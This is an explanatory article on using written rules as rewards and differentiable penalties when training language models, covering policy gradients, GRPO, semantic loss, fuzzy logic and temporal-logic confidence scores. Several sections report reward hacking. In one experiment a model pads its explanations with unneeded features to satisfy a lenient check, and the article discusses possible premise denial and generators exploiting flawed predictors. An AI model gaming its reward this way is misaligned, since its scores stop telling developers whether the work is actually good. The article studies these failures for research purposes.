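# Domain rules as rewards and differentiable scores for language-model reasoning

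## What a rule-based reward is and how it reaches the model

A rule-based reward is a score that a program computes to measure how closely a language model's output follows written rules. During training, developers adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The rules can be a logical constraint, a safety policy, a compliance manual or a marking scheme for exam answers. The approach drew wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with hand-written checks of answers and format.

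A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scored trials, therefore call the model a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The *reward* is the number that an output receives, and training tries to raise the average reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat, which receives 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise. A language model's whole answer usually counts as a single action and receives a single reward at the end.

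Anyone can write down the thermostat's reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation of opportunity cost, and for such tasks developers usually train a *learned reward model*. Annotators, or another AI system, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number r, and train it until the numbers reproduce the choices. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at

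σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the two scores means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that A wins about 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. According to Lambert, OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

### Why people want explicit rules

A learned reward model is a stand-in for what people want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists two other stand-ins, rule-based checks and LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade another model's output.

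A learned reward model gives a score without reasons, which is a problem for anyone who has to answer for the result. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, call the single score opaque and describe rules as "explicit and auditable". Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, credit reward models with interpretability and traceability. But an auditor can trace only the instruction, the pair of answers and the preference, not the grounds for the preference, which are inside the network.

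Suppose a hospital wants every answer about paracetamol to state the maximum daily dose. This requirement can be written as a one-line rule. A pharmacist can read the rule and object to it, and if the recommended limit changes, someone can edit the line before the next training run. To make the same change in a learned reward model, the developers would have to collect new comparisons, retrain the model, and test whether it rewards the correct dose limit or just cautious-sounding answers.

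Rule-based rewards work only where somebody can write the rules. This is harder than it looks even in mathematics, because the same answer can take many equivalent forms and a short program cannot check an informal proof.

### Three meanings of "differentiable"

Authors often call a rule score differentiable, meaning that it has a derivative with respect to some input, so one can calculate how much a small change in that input changes the score. The term is of little use unless the reader knows which input they mean.

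In the most demanding sense, the score has a derivative with respect to the model's output probabilities. Take a rule that no email may carry both the label "urgent" and the label "spam". If the model gives these labels the independent probabilities a and b, it obeys the rule with probability 1 − ab, and the derivative of that with respect to a is −b. Training can follow this derivative straight into the model's weights without sampling any output. Semantic loss, which turns a logical formula into a penalty, works this way. Temporal-logic scores for a chain of reasoning belong here too by their mathematics: they consist of minima and maxima over step-by-step numbers such as the model's confidence, and so they have a derivative almost everywhere. Having the derivative does not oblige anyone to train the language model through it. Free text is the obstacle, because once the model has drawn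 an actual word, a slightly different probability leaves the word as it was or replaces it outright. (Relaxed sampling, which swaps the draw for a smooth blend of words, gets an approximate derivative back.)

A score can be differentiable in a weaker sense, where gradient descent fits the score's own weights. A developer lists yes-or-no judgments about an answer, and an optimizer adjusts how much each one counts until the total ranks example answers correctly. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards for safe refusals work this way. The optimizer differentiates with respect to only these few weights, and it finishes before the language model's training begins.

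Elsewhere, "differentiable" only means "graded". The score can take values between 0 and 1, and training uses it as a black box, without differentiating the rule. The remaining cases all use the score this way, whether it is graded or pass/fail. They are hand-written answer checkers in mathematics, solvers and proof checkers that score reasoning steps, rules that replace or accompany a preference reward model, compliance rules for a financial agent, and rubrics in medicine and science.

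### How a black-box score can still steer the weights

The method that makes this possible is the *policy gradient*. Write θ for the model's weights, π(y) for the probability that the model gives to answer y, and R(y) for the reward of that answer. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y) R(y),

with the sum running over all possible answers. Changing θ changes π. It does not change R(y), because the reward depends on the text of the answer and the text of a given answer is fixed. Hence

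∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y).

Nobody can add up this sum over every possible text, so one more step turns it into an average over samples. Since the derivative of log π is ∇π / π, we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) ∇log π(y):

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over answers y that the model produces. Computing it requires only the derivative of the model's log-probability, which any training library can compute. The reward R(y) just multiplies that derivative, so it could come from a ten-line script or a theorem prover.

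A small example shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. Let a model have just two possible answers, one that obeys the rule and earns 1, and one that breaks it and earns 0. It gives the obedient answer with probability p = σ(θ), so a single number θ controls everything. The derivative of log p is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p. The policy gradient is then

p × 1 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 × (−p) = p(1 − p).

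At p = 0.5 this comes to 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.01, roughly twenty-five times weaker, even though a model that follows the rule one time in a hundred has more need to change. The 0.01 is also an average over samples. About ninety-nine in a hundred receive no reward and give no push, while the remaining one gives a push of 0.99.

These gradient estimates are noisy, so practitioners reduce their variance by subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward on that prompt. This doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so a constant multiplied by ∇log π averages to zero. The reward minus the baseline, called the *advantage*, measures how much better an answer did than expected.

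### GRPO, and groups that teach nothing

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in their work on mathematical reasoning, gets its baseline from the model's other attempts. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer's advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token of the answer receives the same advantage. The full method also limits how far one update can shift a token's probability, and its standard form penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model.

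If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general formula for a correct answer's advantage, which is the square root of the number of wrong answers divided by the number of correct ones. That is √3 here, and with one success in eight it would be √7, about 2.65. A rare success therefore carries a lot of weight, and so does a rare mistake by the checker. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) observes, raising one pushes others down.

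If all four answers earn 0, or all four are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that if the model succeeds with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For the model that obeys its rule one time in a hundred, four samples are unanimous about 96% of the time. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44% of groups are unanimous at the common group size of eight. They also show that for pass-or-fail rewards the length of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so an evenly split group produces the largest update.

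Practitioners mostly try to avoid silent groups, in which every attempt earns the same reward. Lambert reports that many teams keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, and some discard silent groups during training and sample more. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and relative performance, across checkpoints of two GRPO variants. This is consistent with all-zero groups holding training back, but the correlation proves little, since a weaker model fails on more problems whatever the cause of its weakness.

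### Graded scores and sparse ones

The other remedy is to give partial credit. Suppose a checklist has four rules, a pass requires all four, and the model's four answers obey three, one, one and none of them. Pass-or-fail marking gives every answer 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Marking by the share of rules obeyed gives 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. Training then moves the model toward the answer that obeyed the most rules. GRPO needs no changes for this because it accepts any single number as a reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) proposes comparing reward designs by the fraction of prompts on which the sampled answers earn different rewards. In programming tasks, developers can get a graded score by counting the unit tests that a program passes.

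People often confuse this with the difference between sparse and dense rewards, which concerns where in an answer the reward falls. An outcome reward is sparse because it arrives only at the last token, but it can still be graded. A process reward is denser because it scores each step of the reasoning. Zhong and colleagues list density as an advantage of process rewards, and the cost of the training data and the difficulty of defining a good step as disadvantages.

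Partial credit can amplify grader noise under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards, so four answers that score 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 get the same advantages as four that score 1, 0, 0 and 0 (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that many implementations add to the divisor). This is fine if the extra 0.01 reflects a real improvement, but if it is noise, the model trains on it as strongly as on a full-point difference. Lambert warns more broadly that reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit a reward when the reward is a smooth surface. Each additional level of partial credit gives the model another way to raise its score, and some of these ways don't improve the answer.

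### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while failing to improve, or harming, what the reward was meant to measure. Unlike an overfitted model, which scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones, a model that hacks its reward scores well on new examples too, and the fault is in the measure itself. Lambert connects this with Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

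An explicit rule can still reward wrong answers. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model must translate six digits into a string of twelve 1s and 2s, but the checker looks only at the last two characters. Its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, is perfect. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, can be very low because 1,024 of the 4,096 possible strings end in the right pair and only one of them is correct. GRPO gives the correct string and a wrong string with the right ending the same advantage, since both earn the same reward.

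The most direct measurement comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses a task where the true reward can be computed. The task is based on access rules of the kind that decide whether a software agent may use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, which together allow 124,416 combinations. A program can check them all and list exactly which features settled each decision. The model had to explain decisions, and the true reward measured whether it cited the features that mattered and left out the rest.

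Training on this exact reward for 150 steps raised the model's score on unseen rule sets from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. The researchers then substituted a simpler check, which tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. By the end of training, the model scored 0.940 on this check, but its true score had fallen to 0.667. It had learned to cite unnecessary features, in one case listing eight when three were enough, because adding features never makes a list less sufficient. A third check tested only whether the explanation named the right decision. The model could already do that, so the answers in nearly every group received the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal.

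Pan and colleagues rate the risk of hacking as low for rule-based rewards, arguing that verifiable signals are hard to exploit. This is plausible when the check determines whether the answer is right. But the padded explanations exploited a deterministic program with no neural network in it, while an LLM judge did no measurable harm in the same series of runs. The experiments used small models of about four billion parameters and one narrow task, so they support few conclusions about judges in general. Arunkumar and colleagues also report that the sufficiency check's effect was harmful in all ten replication runs and clearly distinguishable from noise in seven, but that its size did not replicate.

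Their tests also show a limit of auditing. When they deleted one important rule from the access list, about 10% of all decisions changed, but a reader of the shortened list would find nothing wrong with any line. Finding the omission requires comparison with the complete list, which seldom exists outside a constructed task.

So researchers check the training reward against a second evaluator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training grader's scores with the unanimous verdicts of three frontier models from different companies, and treats the panel as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". In medicine and science, the panel members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which is good but leaves considerable room for error. An older method splits a set of human preferences in half, trains a reward model on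 each half, and optimizes against one while tracking scores from the other. In an experiment that Lambert describes, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. However, both reward models had learned from the same pool of preferences, so the comparison would not have revealed a bias the annotators shared.

A claim that a rule score is reliable is incomplete unless we know what the score was compared with and who or what judged the results. Beating an untrained model is easier than beating a well-made learned reward model. A high score from the checker used in training is also weaker evidence than one from people who never saw that checker.

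## Semantic loss, which turns logical rules into a differentiable penalty

Semantic loss is a penalty that grows as a network's outputs become less likely to satisfy a logical formula. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defined it for networks that output a probability for each of several yes-or-no statements. The penalty is differentiable with respect to those probabilities, so training on it needs no policy gradient. Developers multiply the penalty by a weight they choose and add it to their existing loss.

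Semantic loss applies the rule only during training. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, contrast such penalties with methods that build the rule into the network's structure, so that it still applies when the network answers.

To compute the penalty, take n statements and let p_i be the network's probability that statement i is true. An assignment marks every statement true or false. If the statements are independent, the probability of an assignment is the product of p_i for each true statement and 1 − p_i for each false one. Semantic loss adds up these products over the assignments x that satisfy the formula α, and takes minus the logarithm:

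L = −log Σ_{x satisfies α} Π_{i true in x} p_i × Π_{i false in x} (1 − p_i).

The sum is the probability that the formula is true if each statement is independently true with probability p_i. Computer scientists call this kind of sum weighted model counting, because in logic a "model" of a formula is an assignment that makes it true.

### Obeying "if A then B" by giving up A

Take the rule that if a drug is an opioid (A), it carries a risk of dependence (B). Suppose that for some drug the network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.6. The rule is broken only when A is true and B is false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The network therefore satisfies the rule with probability 0.64, and the loss is −ln 0.64 ≈ 0.446.

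Writing a and b for the two probabilities, the satisfaction probability is S = 1 − a(1 − b), and the derivatives of the loss are

∂L/∂b = −a / S ≈ −1.41 and ∂L/∂a = (1 − b) / S ≈ +0.625.

Gradient descent moves each probability against its derivative, so it raises b and lowers a. Both changes are logically sound, since an "if" rule holds whenever its premise is false. But whoever wrote this rule wanted to teach the network about dependence, not to lower the probability it assigns to morphine being an opioid.

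Which change is larger depends on which probability the network is less sure of. A network usually produces a raw score and converts it into a probability p with the sigmoid function σ, which multiplies each derivative by p(1 − p). In the example, the derivatives are about −0.34 for B's score and +0.06 for A's, so training mostly corrects B. If instead a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, they are −0.12 for B and +0.47 for A. When a network is confidently wrong about the conclusion and unsure of the premise, training will mostly lower the premise's probability.

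Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, deal with this by adding known facts to the formula. If A is known to be true, the formula becomes "A, and if A then B", which only one assignment satisfies. In the opioid example, the formula's probability is 0.54, and both derivatives are now negative, so training raises both a and b. The loss becomes −log a − log b, which is ordinary supervised training with "true" as the label for each statement. The logic is then used only before training, to deduce the label for B so that nobody has to write it by hand.

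### Fuzzy truth values

Fuzzy logic is an older way to make a formula differentiable. It gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "if" with arithmetic. Łukasiewicz logic scores the opioid rule as min(1, 1 − a + b) = 0.7, while another common version uses max(1 − a, b) and gives 0.6. A third version scores "x or y" as x + y − xy and gives 0.64, which happens to equal the probability.

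The choice changes what the network learns. The Łukasiewicz score rises as fast when b increases as when a decreases, and it reaches a perfect 1 as soon as b equals a. Two statements at 0.5 therefore fully satisfy the rule, although two independent fair coin flips would break it a quarter of the time. The maximum depends only on the larger of 1 − a and b, so in this example the network learns about B but not about A.

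Fuzzy scores can also depend on a rule's wording. "Not A, or B" means the same as "not A, or both A and B", yet the third version gives the first wording a score of 0.64 and the second 0.1 + 0.54 − 0.054 = 0.586. Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss gives logically equivalent formulas the same value, and that it is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets their list of axioms. They also ran into the wording problem in practice when encoding the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. One fuzzy encoding always equaled 1 and another stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave the network a useful training signal.

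Fuzzy scores take little computation, however, and researchers have used them to train language models. *Neuro-symbolic Training for Reasoning over Spatial Language* (2024) starts from 79 rules about spatial relations, such as the converse rule that if the lamp is left of the chair, the chair is right of the lamp. For each training question, the researchers turn the reasoning steps that lead to the answer into constraints on the model's answers and penalize violations with a fuzzy score. The rule base can be incomplete, but every training example needs an annotated chain of reasoning.

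### What the counting costs

A set of n statements has 2^n assignments, more than a billion for n = 30. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm is fast on every formula.

Xu and colleagues get around this for many useful formulas by compiling them into circuits of AND and OR gates. For instance, "exactly one of three statements is true" becomes an OR of three cases: only the first is true, only the second, or only the third. No two cases can hold together, so their probabilities add. Within each case, the parts of an AND concern different statements, so their probabilities multiply. Replacing OR with addition and AND with multiplication gives an arithmetic program that computes the satisfaction probability in one pass and all the derivatives in another. The time this takes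 is proportional to the circuit's size, but for some formulas the circuit is exponentially large.

The 2018 experiments tested the penalty on a hard formula. A small network had to find shortest paths on a four-by-four grid with some edges missing. The penalty raised the share of outputs that were valid paths between the right endpoints from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of fully correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. Most of the valid paths were still wrong, as expected, because the formula requires a valid path but not the shortest one. The share of individual edges that the network labeled correctly fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%.

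### Language models that answer yes or no

Calanzone and colleagues apply semantic loss to a language model by asking it about each fact separately. They prompt the model with "Is a daffodil a flower?" and take the probability that the next token is "Yes". A second prompt asks whether a daffodil is mortal, and the two probabilities go into the formula. This doesn't require sampling text, so the loss remains differentiable.

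The data came from BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and 2,224 if-then rules. The training set held 1,072 facts about 7 entities, and the test set held 12,636 facts about 85 entities not seen in training. The model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. In the main experiment, it trained on premises and rules and had to infer the conclusions.

The researchers compared it with the same model before training, with ordinary fine-tuning, and with ConCoRD. ConCoRD leaves the model unchanged. Each time the model answers, a second neural network checks the answers for contradictions, and a solver picks the most consistent set. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Consistency is the share of rules that the model's answers satisfy, counting only rules whose premise the model labels true.

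| Training on BeliefBank | F1, premises | F1, all facts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, with ConCoRD | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning, premises only | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss, premises only | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% of all facts | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss, 10% of all facts | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning, 75% of all facts | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
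| Semantic loss, 75% of all facts | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The gap between 0.96 and 0.03 is due more to the weak baseline than to the rules. Around 90% of the facts are false, and the fine-tuned baseline learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. When ordinary fine-tuning uses a tenth of all the facts, including some conclusions, semantic loss scores 0.03 higher on consistency and 0.02 lower on F1. With three quarters of the facts, semantic loss has no advantage. The method is therefore most useful where people have rules and few labels. The comparison with ConCoRD is more impressive because the model trained with semantic loss beats it without a solver at answering time, although ConCoRD had no training on these facts.

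The consistency score skips every rule whose premise the model rejects, so a model could raise its score by rejecting premises (premise denial). F1 on the premises, which helps check for this, rose from 0.52 to 0.79 in the main experiment. That is reassuring, but with a tenth of the facts it ended at 0.45, lower than it started. Premise denial could have caused that drop, but so could accepting too many false premises.

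All the test entities were new to the model, but the rules were the same. The researchers suggest that the model transfers rules between entities that it represents similarly. The result is evidence of transfer between entities, but it does not show whether a model trained this way would follow a rule it had never seen. The experiment did not include a learned reward model; the closest component was ConCoRD's contradiction detector.

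### A token's probability is not a degree of belief

Word probabilities in running text are harder to interpret as belief than the probability of "Yes" after a direct question. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small model that assigns "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an". The completed sentence would be true, but dozens of other continuations would also be true, and the probability is divided among them. The researchers therefore rescale each probability by the estimated number of plausible continuations before putting it into a formula.

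They also correct for chance, since a satisfaction probability means little unless we know how often random assignments satisfy the formula. If fair coin flips set A and B, "if A then B" holds 75% of the time, because three of the four assignments satisfy it. The network in the opioid example, at 0.64, does worse than chance. On their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 means the rule is always satisfied, it scores (0.64 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −0.44.

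In tests by Richardson and colleagues, the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, beat chance on 79.7% of simple implications, while the 12-billion-parameter version did so on only 45.2%. Llama and Qwen models also scored lower as they got larger. The larger models tend to give more probability to the specific completion ("a golden retriever is a dog") than to the general one ("a golden retriever is a mammal"). This formally violates the rule "if dog, then mammal", but it is also how people talk. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Using this score as a training penalty might make a model less likely to call a retriever a dog.

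The same paper gives a reason to keep next-token training as the main method. Next-token training is semantic loss for the formula "every token of this text is a valid continuation", which only one assignment satisfies. An implication excludes only one assignment in four, so it carries much less information. The researchers conclude that replacing next-token training with rule penalties may not give a stronger signal. They support this with an equation in which the gradient grows with the information in the rule. However, the equation's factors multiply out to 1/S, the usual derivative of a logarithm, so it does not by itself show that stricter rules give a stronger training signal. The researchers did not train models with these losses at scale.

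### Rules about whole passages

Semantic loss is harder to compute when a rule concerns a whole answer, as most rules that experts care about do. The model's probability for the fifth token depends on the first four, so finding the probability that the fifth token is "not" requires a sum over every possible four-token opening. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 of these. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that even a one-variable question like this is #P-hard for models that write one token after another. Compiling the formula no longer helps, because the difficulty now comes from the model's distribution.

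Pseudo-semantic loss approximates the probability that the model's output satisfies the rule by considering only outputs close to one sample. The model first writes a complete output. At each position, the method tries every possible token, keeping the rest unchanged, and computes the model's probability for each altered version. From these it gets the probability of each token at that position given the tokens at all other positions. It then treats the positions as independent, as the circuit requires, and computes semantic loss as before.

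Suppose the rule bans a word, and this procedure gives the word a probability of 0.1 at one position, 0.2 at another, and zero elsewhere. The satisfaction probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the loss is about 0.33. If the sample doesn't contain the word, a pass-or-fail check would accept it without penalizing those two probabilities, whereas minimizing the pseudo-semantic loss lowers both.

The procedure requires extra computation. For a sudoku grid, with 81 cells and nine digits, it scores 729 sequences per sample. For twenty tokens of English, the full procedure would have to score about a million. The approximation is also local. Ahmed and colleagues found that it stayed close to GPT-2's distribution around the sample but had much lower entropy, about 35 bits compared with GPT-2's 81, so the loss has little effect on outputs that look very different from the sample.

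On sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, the loss raised a recurrent network's share of solved puzzles from 22.4% to 28.2%. In a path-finding task on maps from the game Warcraft, the share of valid paths rose from 76.6% to 79.0% and the share of optimal paths from 62% to 66%.

The language experiment used the rule that the output must not contain any word from a list of slurs and profanities. It added this rule to SGEAT, a method that fine-tunes GPT-2 on those of its own outputs that score low for toxicity. It then measured how often at least one of 25 completions per prompt was toxic according to Perspective API, a learned classifier. This happened for 34.1% of prompts with GPT-2, 14.1% with SGEAT, and 9.8% with SGEAT plus the rule. Adding the rule did not reduce fluency further. However, blocking the listed words while SGEAT generated text lowered its rate to 10.7%, achieving most of the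 improvement over SGEAT without any new training. Perspective may also score text as more toxic because it contains the listed words, in which case part of the improvement would reflect reduced swearing rather than reduced hostility.

### Relaxed sampling

Another option is relaxed sampling, which makes the draw itself approximately differentiable. One can draw an exact sample by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picking the token with the largest result. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces that last step with a softmax, a smooth function that turns the noisy scores into shares of a blend. If three tokens have noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.1, the top token gets more than 99.99%. Lower temperatures approximate real sampling better, but the derivative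 is then close to zero except when two scores nearly tie.

The scorer must be able to process such a blend, which a neural network can do because it takes numbers as input. If the scorer is a script that looks for a forbidden phrase, a developer would first have to write a smooth version of the rule.

*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) uses the method to design DNA and proteins. Its generators are diffusion models, which start with a fully masked sequence and fill it in over many steps, and training backpropagates the reward's gradient through those steps. The study shows that gradients can pass through discrete sampling, but it does not test explicit rules, because its rewards were learned predictors of gene activity and protein stability.

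It also shows how effectively gradient-based optimization can exploit a flawed score. For DNA, the researchers split their data, trained one activity predictor on each part, optimized against one and evaluated with the other. Median predicted activity rose from 0.17 to 5.61, and reached 6.44 when they dropped the penalty that keeps the generator close to its original version. They also used an independent classifier to predict whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell, as active sequences of this kind should be. It accepted 92.5% of the sequences made with the penalty but only 82.5% of those made without it. Wang and colleagues explain that the two parts of the data contained many similar regions, so the second predictor shared the first one's flaws.

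In the protein task, all sequences designed without the penalty passed the predictor's stability test, but only 34.1% also folded into the target shape according to a structure-prediction model. That is no better than the 34.4% from the generator before fine-tuning. With the penalty, 78.6% passed both tests.

### When a language model writes the formula

All these methods need someone who can turn domain knowledge into logic. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for this step. Across 18 tasks, including sudoku, road scenes and sushi preferences, a language model read a description of the constraint and wrote a formula. The researchers then used the formula to train small classifiers. "Differentiable" here refers to the classifiers' outputs, and the language model's weights never change.

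An expert can read and correct such a formula, but must read it carefully. The paper's opening example is the rule that a self-driving car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. As a formula, this forbids waiting at a green light when the road is clear. It also allows driving through a red light, because an "if" rule is satisfied whenever its premise is false.

The researchers checked each formula by comparing the assignments it allows with those an expert's formula allows. Given detailed descriptions, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote usable formulas for all 18 tasks, and 16 were equivalent to the expert's. Given vaguer descriptions, it wrote usable formulas for 16 tasks, only nine of them equivalent, so accuracy still seems to depend largely on how well the task is described.

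Adding semantic loss with a correct formula changed the classifiers' F1 by about 0 to 0.02 on average. Sudoku gained the most, 0.11 to 0.15, but this gain is less certain than it looks because the sudoku network's F1 without the penalty was 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.10 over five training runs.

The effect on rule compliance was larger. On the sushi task, where the network must output a valid ranking, the share of valid outputs rose from 6% to between 88% and 97%. With the expert's formula, however, F1 on that task rose only from 0.16 to 0.18, so the network had learned to produce valid rankings without learning much about people's sushi preferences. Full consistency was rare on the difficult tasks. Sudoku networks satisfied the rules on 11% of puzzles without the penalty and on 23% to 42% with it, depending on which of three formulas was used. The formulas were logically equivalent,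 and equivalent formulas give the same semantic loss, so the spread must come from something else, such as random variation between training runs.

Wrong formulas hurt performance when they were too strict. For one visual-logic task, the small model qwen3-8b wrote a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid assignments. Training with it lowered consistency with the true rule from 0.66 to 0.42 and reduced F1 by 0.05. Bortolotti and colleagues consider overly lenient formulas much less harmful, since the ordinary training labels can make up for what the formula fails to forbid. For semantic loss, their evidence for this is thin. On the Warcraft task, two equally lenient formulas both improved consistency, but one raised F1 by 0.07 and the other lowered it by 0.16, with large variation between runs.

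The researchers also tried the same formulas in a semantic probabilistic layer, which gives every forbidden output a probability of exactly zero. With detailed descriptions, every usable formula produced fully consistent predictions, even on sudoku. But if a formula wrongly excludes a correct answer, the network can no longer produce that answer. With the overly strict formula from qwen3-8b, the layer's F1 was 0.11 lower than with the expert's formula.

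## Temporal-logic scores for a chain of reasoning

Semantic loss scores an unordered set of statements, but some rules concern order and time. For example, a model's confidence must never fall below some level, or an agent must look up a price before quoting it. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing such rules about numbers that change over time. Engineers use it to check robots, traffic and medical systems, and researchers have recently applied it to the confidence of language models as they reason step by step.

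### Margins, minima and maxima

An STL formula starts from an inequality, such as "confidence is at least 0.5", and adds operators. "Always" requires the inequality to hold at every step of an interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at at least one step. Each formula gives a sequence a *robustness* score, which is positive if the sequence obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) describes the size of the score as roughly how far the sequence could shift before it switched between obeying the rule and breaking it.

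For the inequality "at least c", the score at a single step is the value minus c, called the margin. "Always" takes the minimum of the margins across steps, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the minimum of the scores it combines and "or" takes the maximum, as in one kind of fuzzy logic. "Not" reverses the sign of the score.

Suppose a model's confidence over four reasoning steps is 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. Under the rule "always at least 0.5", the margins are 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The score is the smallest margin, −0.1, so the chain broke the rule by 0.1, at the third step. Averaging the confidences would give 0.7 and hide the dip. Rules can also apply to changes between steps. Under "never drop by more than 0.25", the changes of −0.2, −0.3 and +0.4 have margins of 0.05, −0.05 and 0.65. The score is −0.05 because confidence fell too far between the second and third steps.

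The minimum ignores the units of the margins it compares. In one of Kapoor and colleagues' tasks, a cart had to stay within 0.1 of the center of its track while keeping a pole within 12 degrees of upright. The score could never exceed 0.1, however straight the pole stood. A rule that combines confidence with word count, for example, needs the two on comparable scales first.

### A smooth minimum

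The derivative of the exact minimum is 1 with respect to the lowest step's confidence and 0 with respect to the others. An optimizer therefore works on one step at a time and switches abruptly when another becomes the lowest. A common remedy is the smooth form

softmin(x) = −(1/k) ln Σ exp(−k x_i),

where the x_i are the margins and k controls the sharpness. With k = 10, the four margins in the example give about −0.107, close to the exact −0.1. The third step receives about 93% of the gradient and the second about 5%. With k = 1, the third step's share falls to 33% and the score to −1.20, which is useless as a margin.

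This smooth score is never higher than the exact one, and for n steps it can be up to ln(n)/k lower. At k = 10, a chain of fifty steps, each with a margin of 0.3, scores 0.3 − 0.39 = −0.09, as if it had broken the rule. Replacing the sum with an average removes this penalty on length but can make a chain that breaks the rule appear to obey it. The four-step example then scores +0.03. Developers who rely on the sign should compute the exact minimum for reporting and keep the smooth score for optimization.

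### From hand-written rules to mined ones

In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025) wrote three rules by hand: confidence should eventually pass a threshold, not drop abruptly, and not change much between steps. They chose the thresholds by trying many values on held-out data.

*Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, searches for the formulas automatically. It splits each response into segments and uses the average token probability in each segment as the confidence at that step. The search starts from 14 simple templates, such as "always above a threshold" or "low near the end". It fits their thresholds to separate correct responses from incorrect ones, then combines the useful templates into longer formulas.

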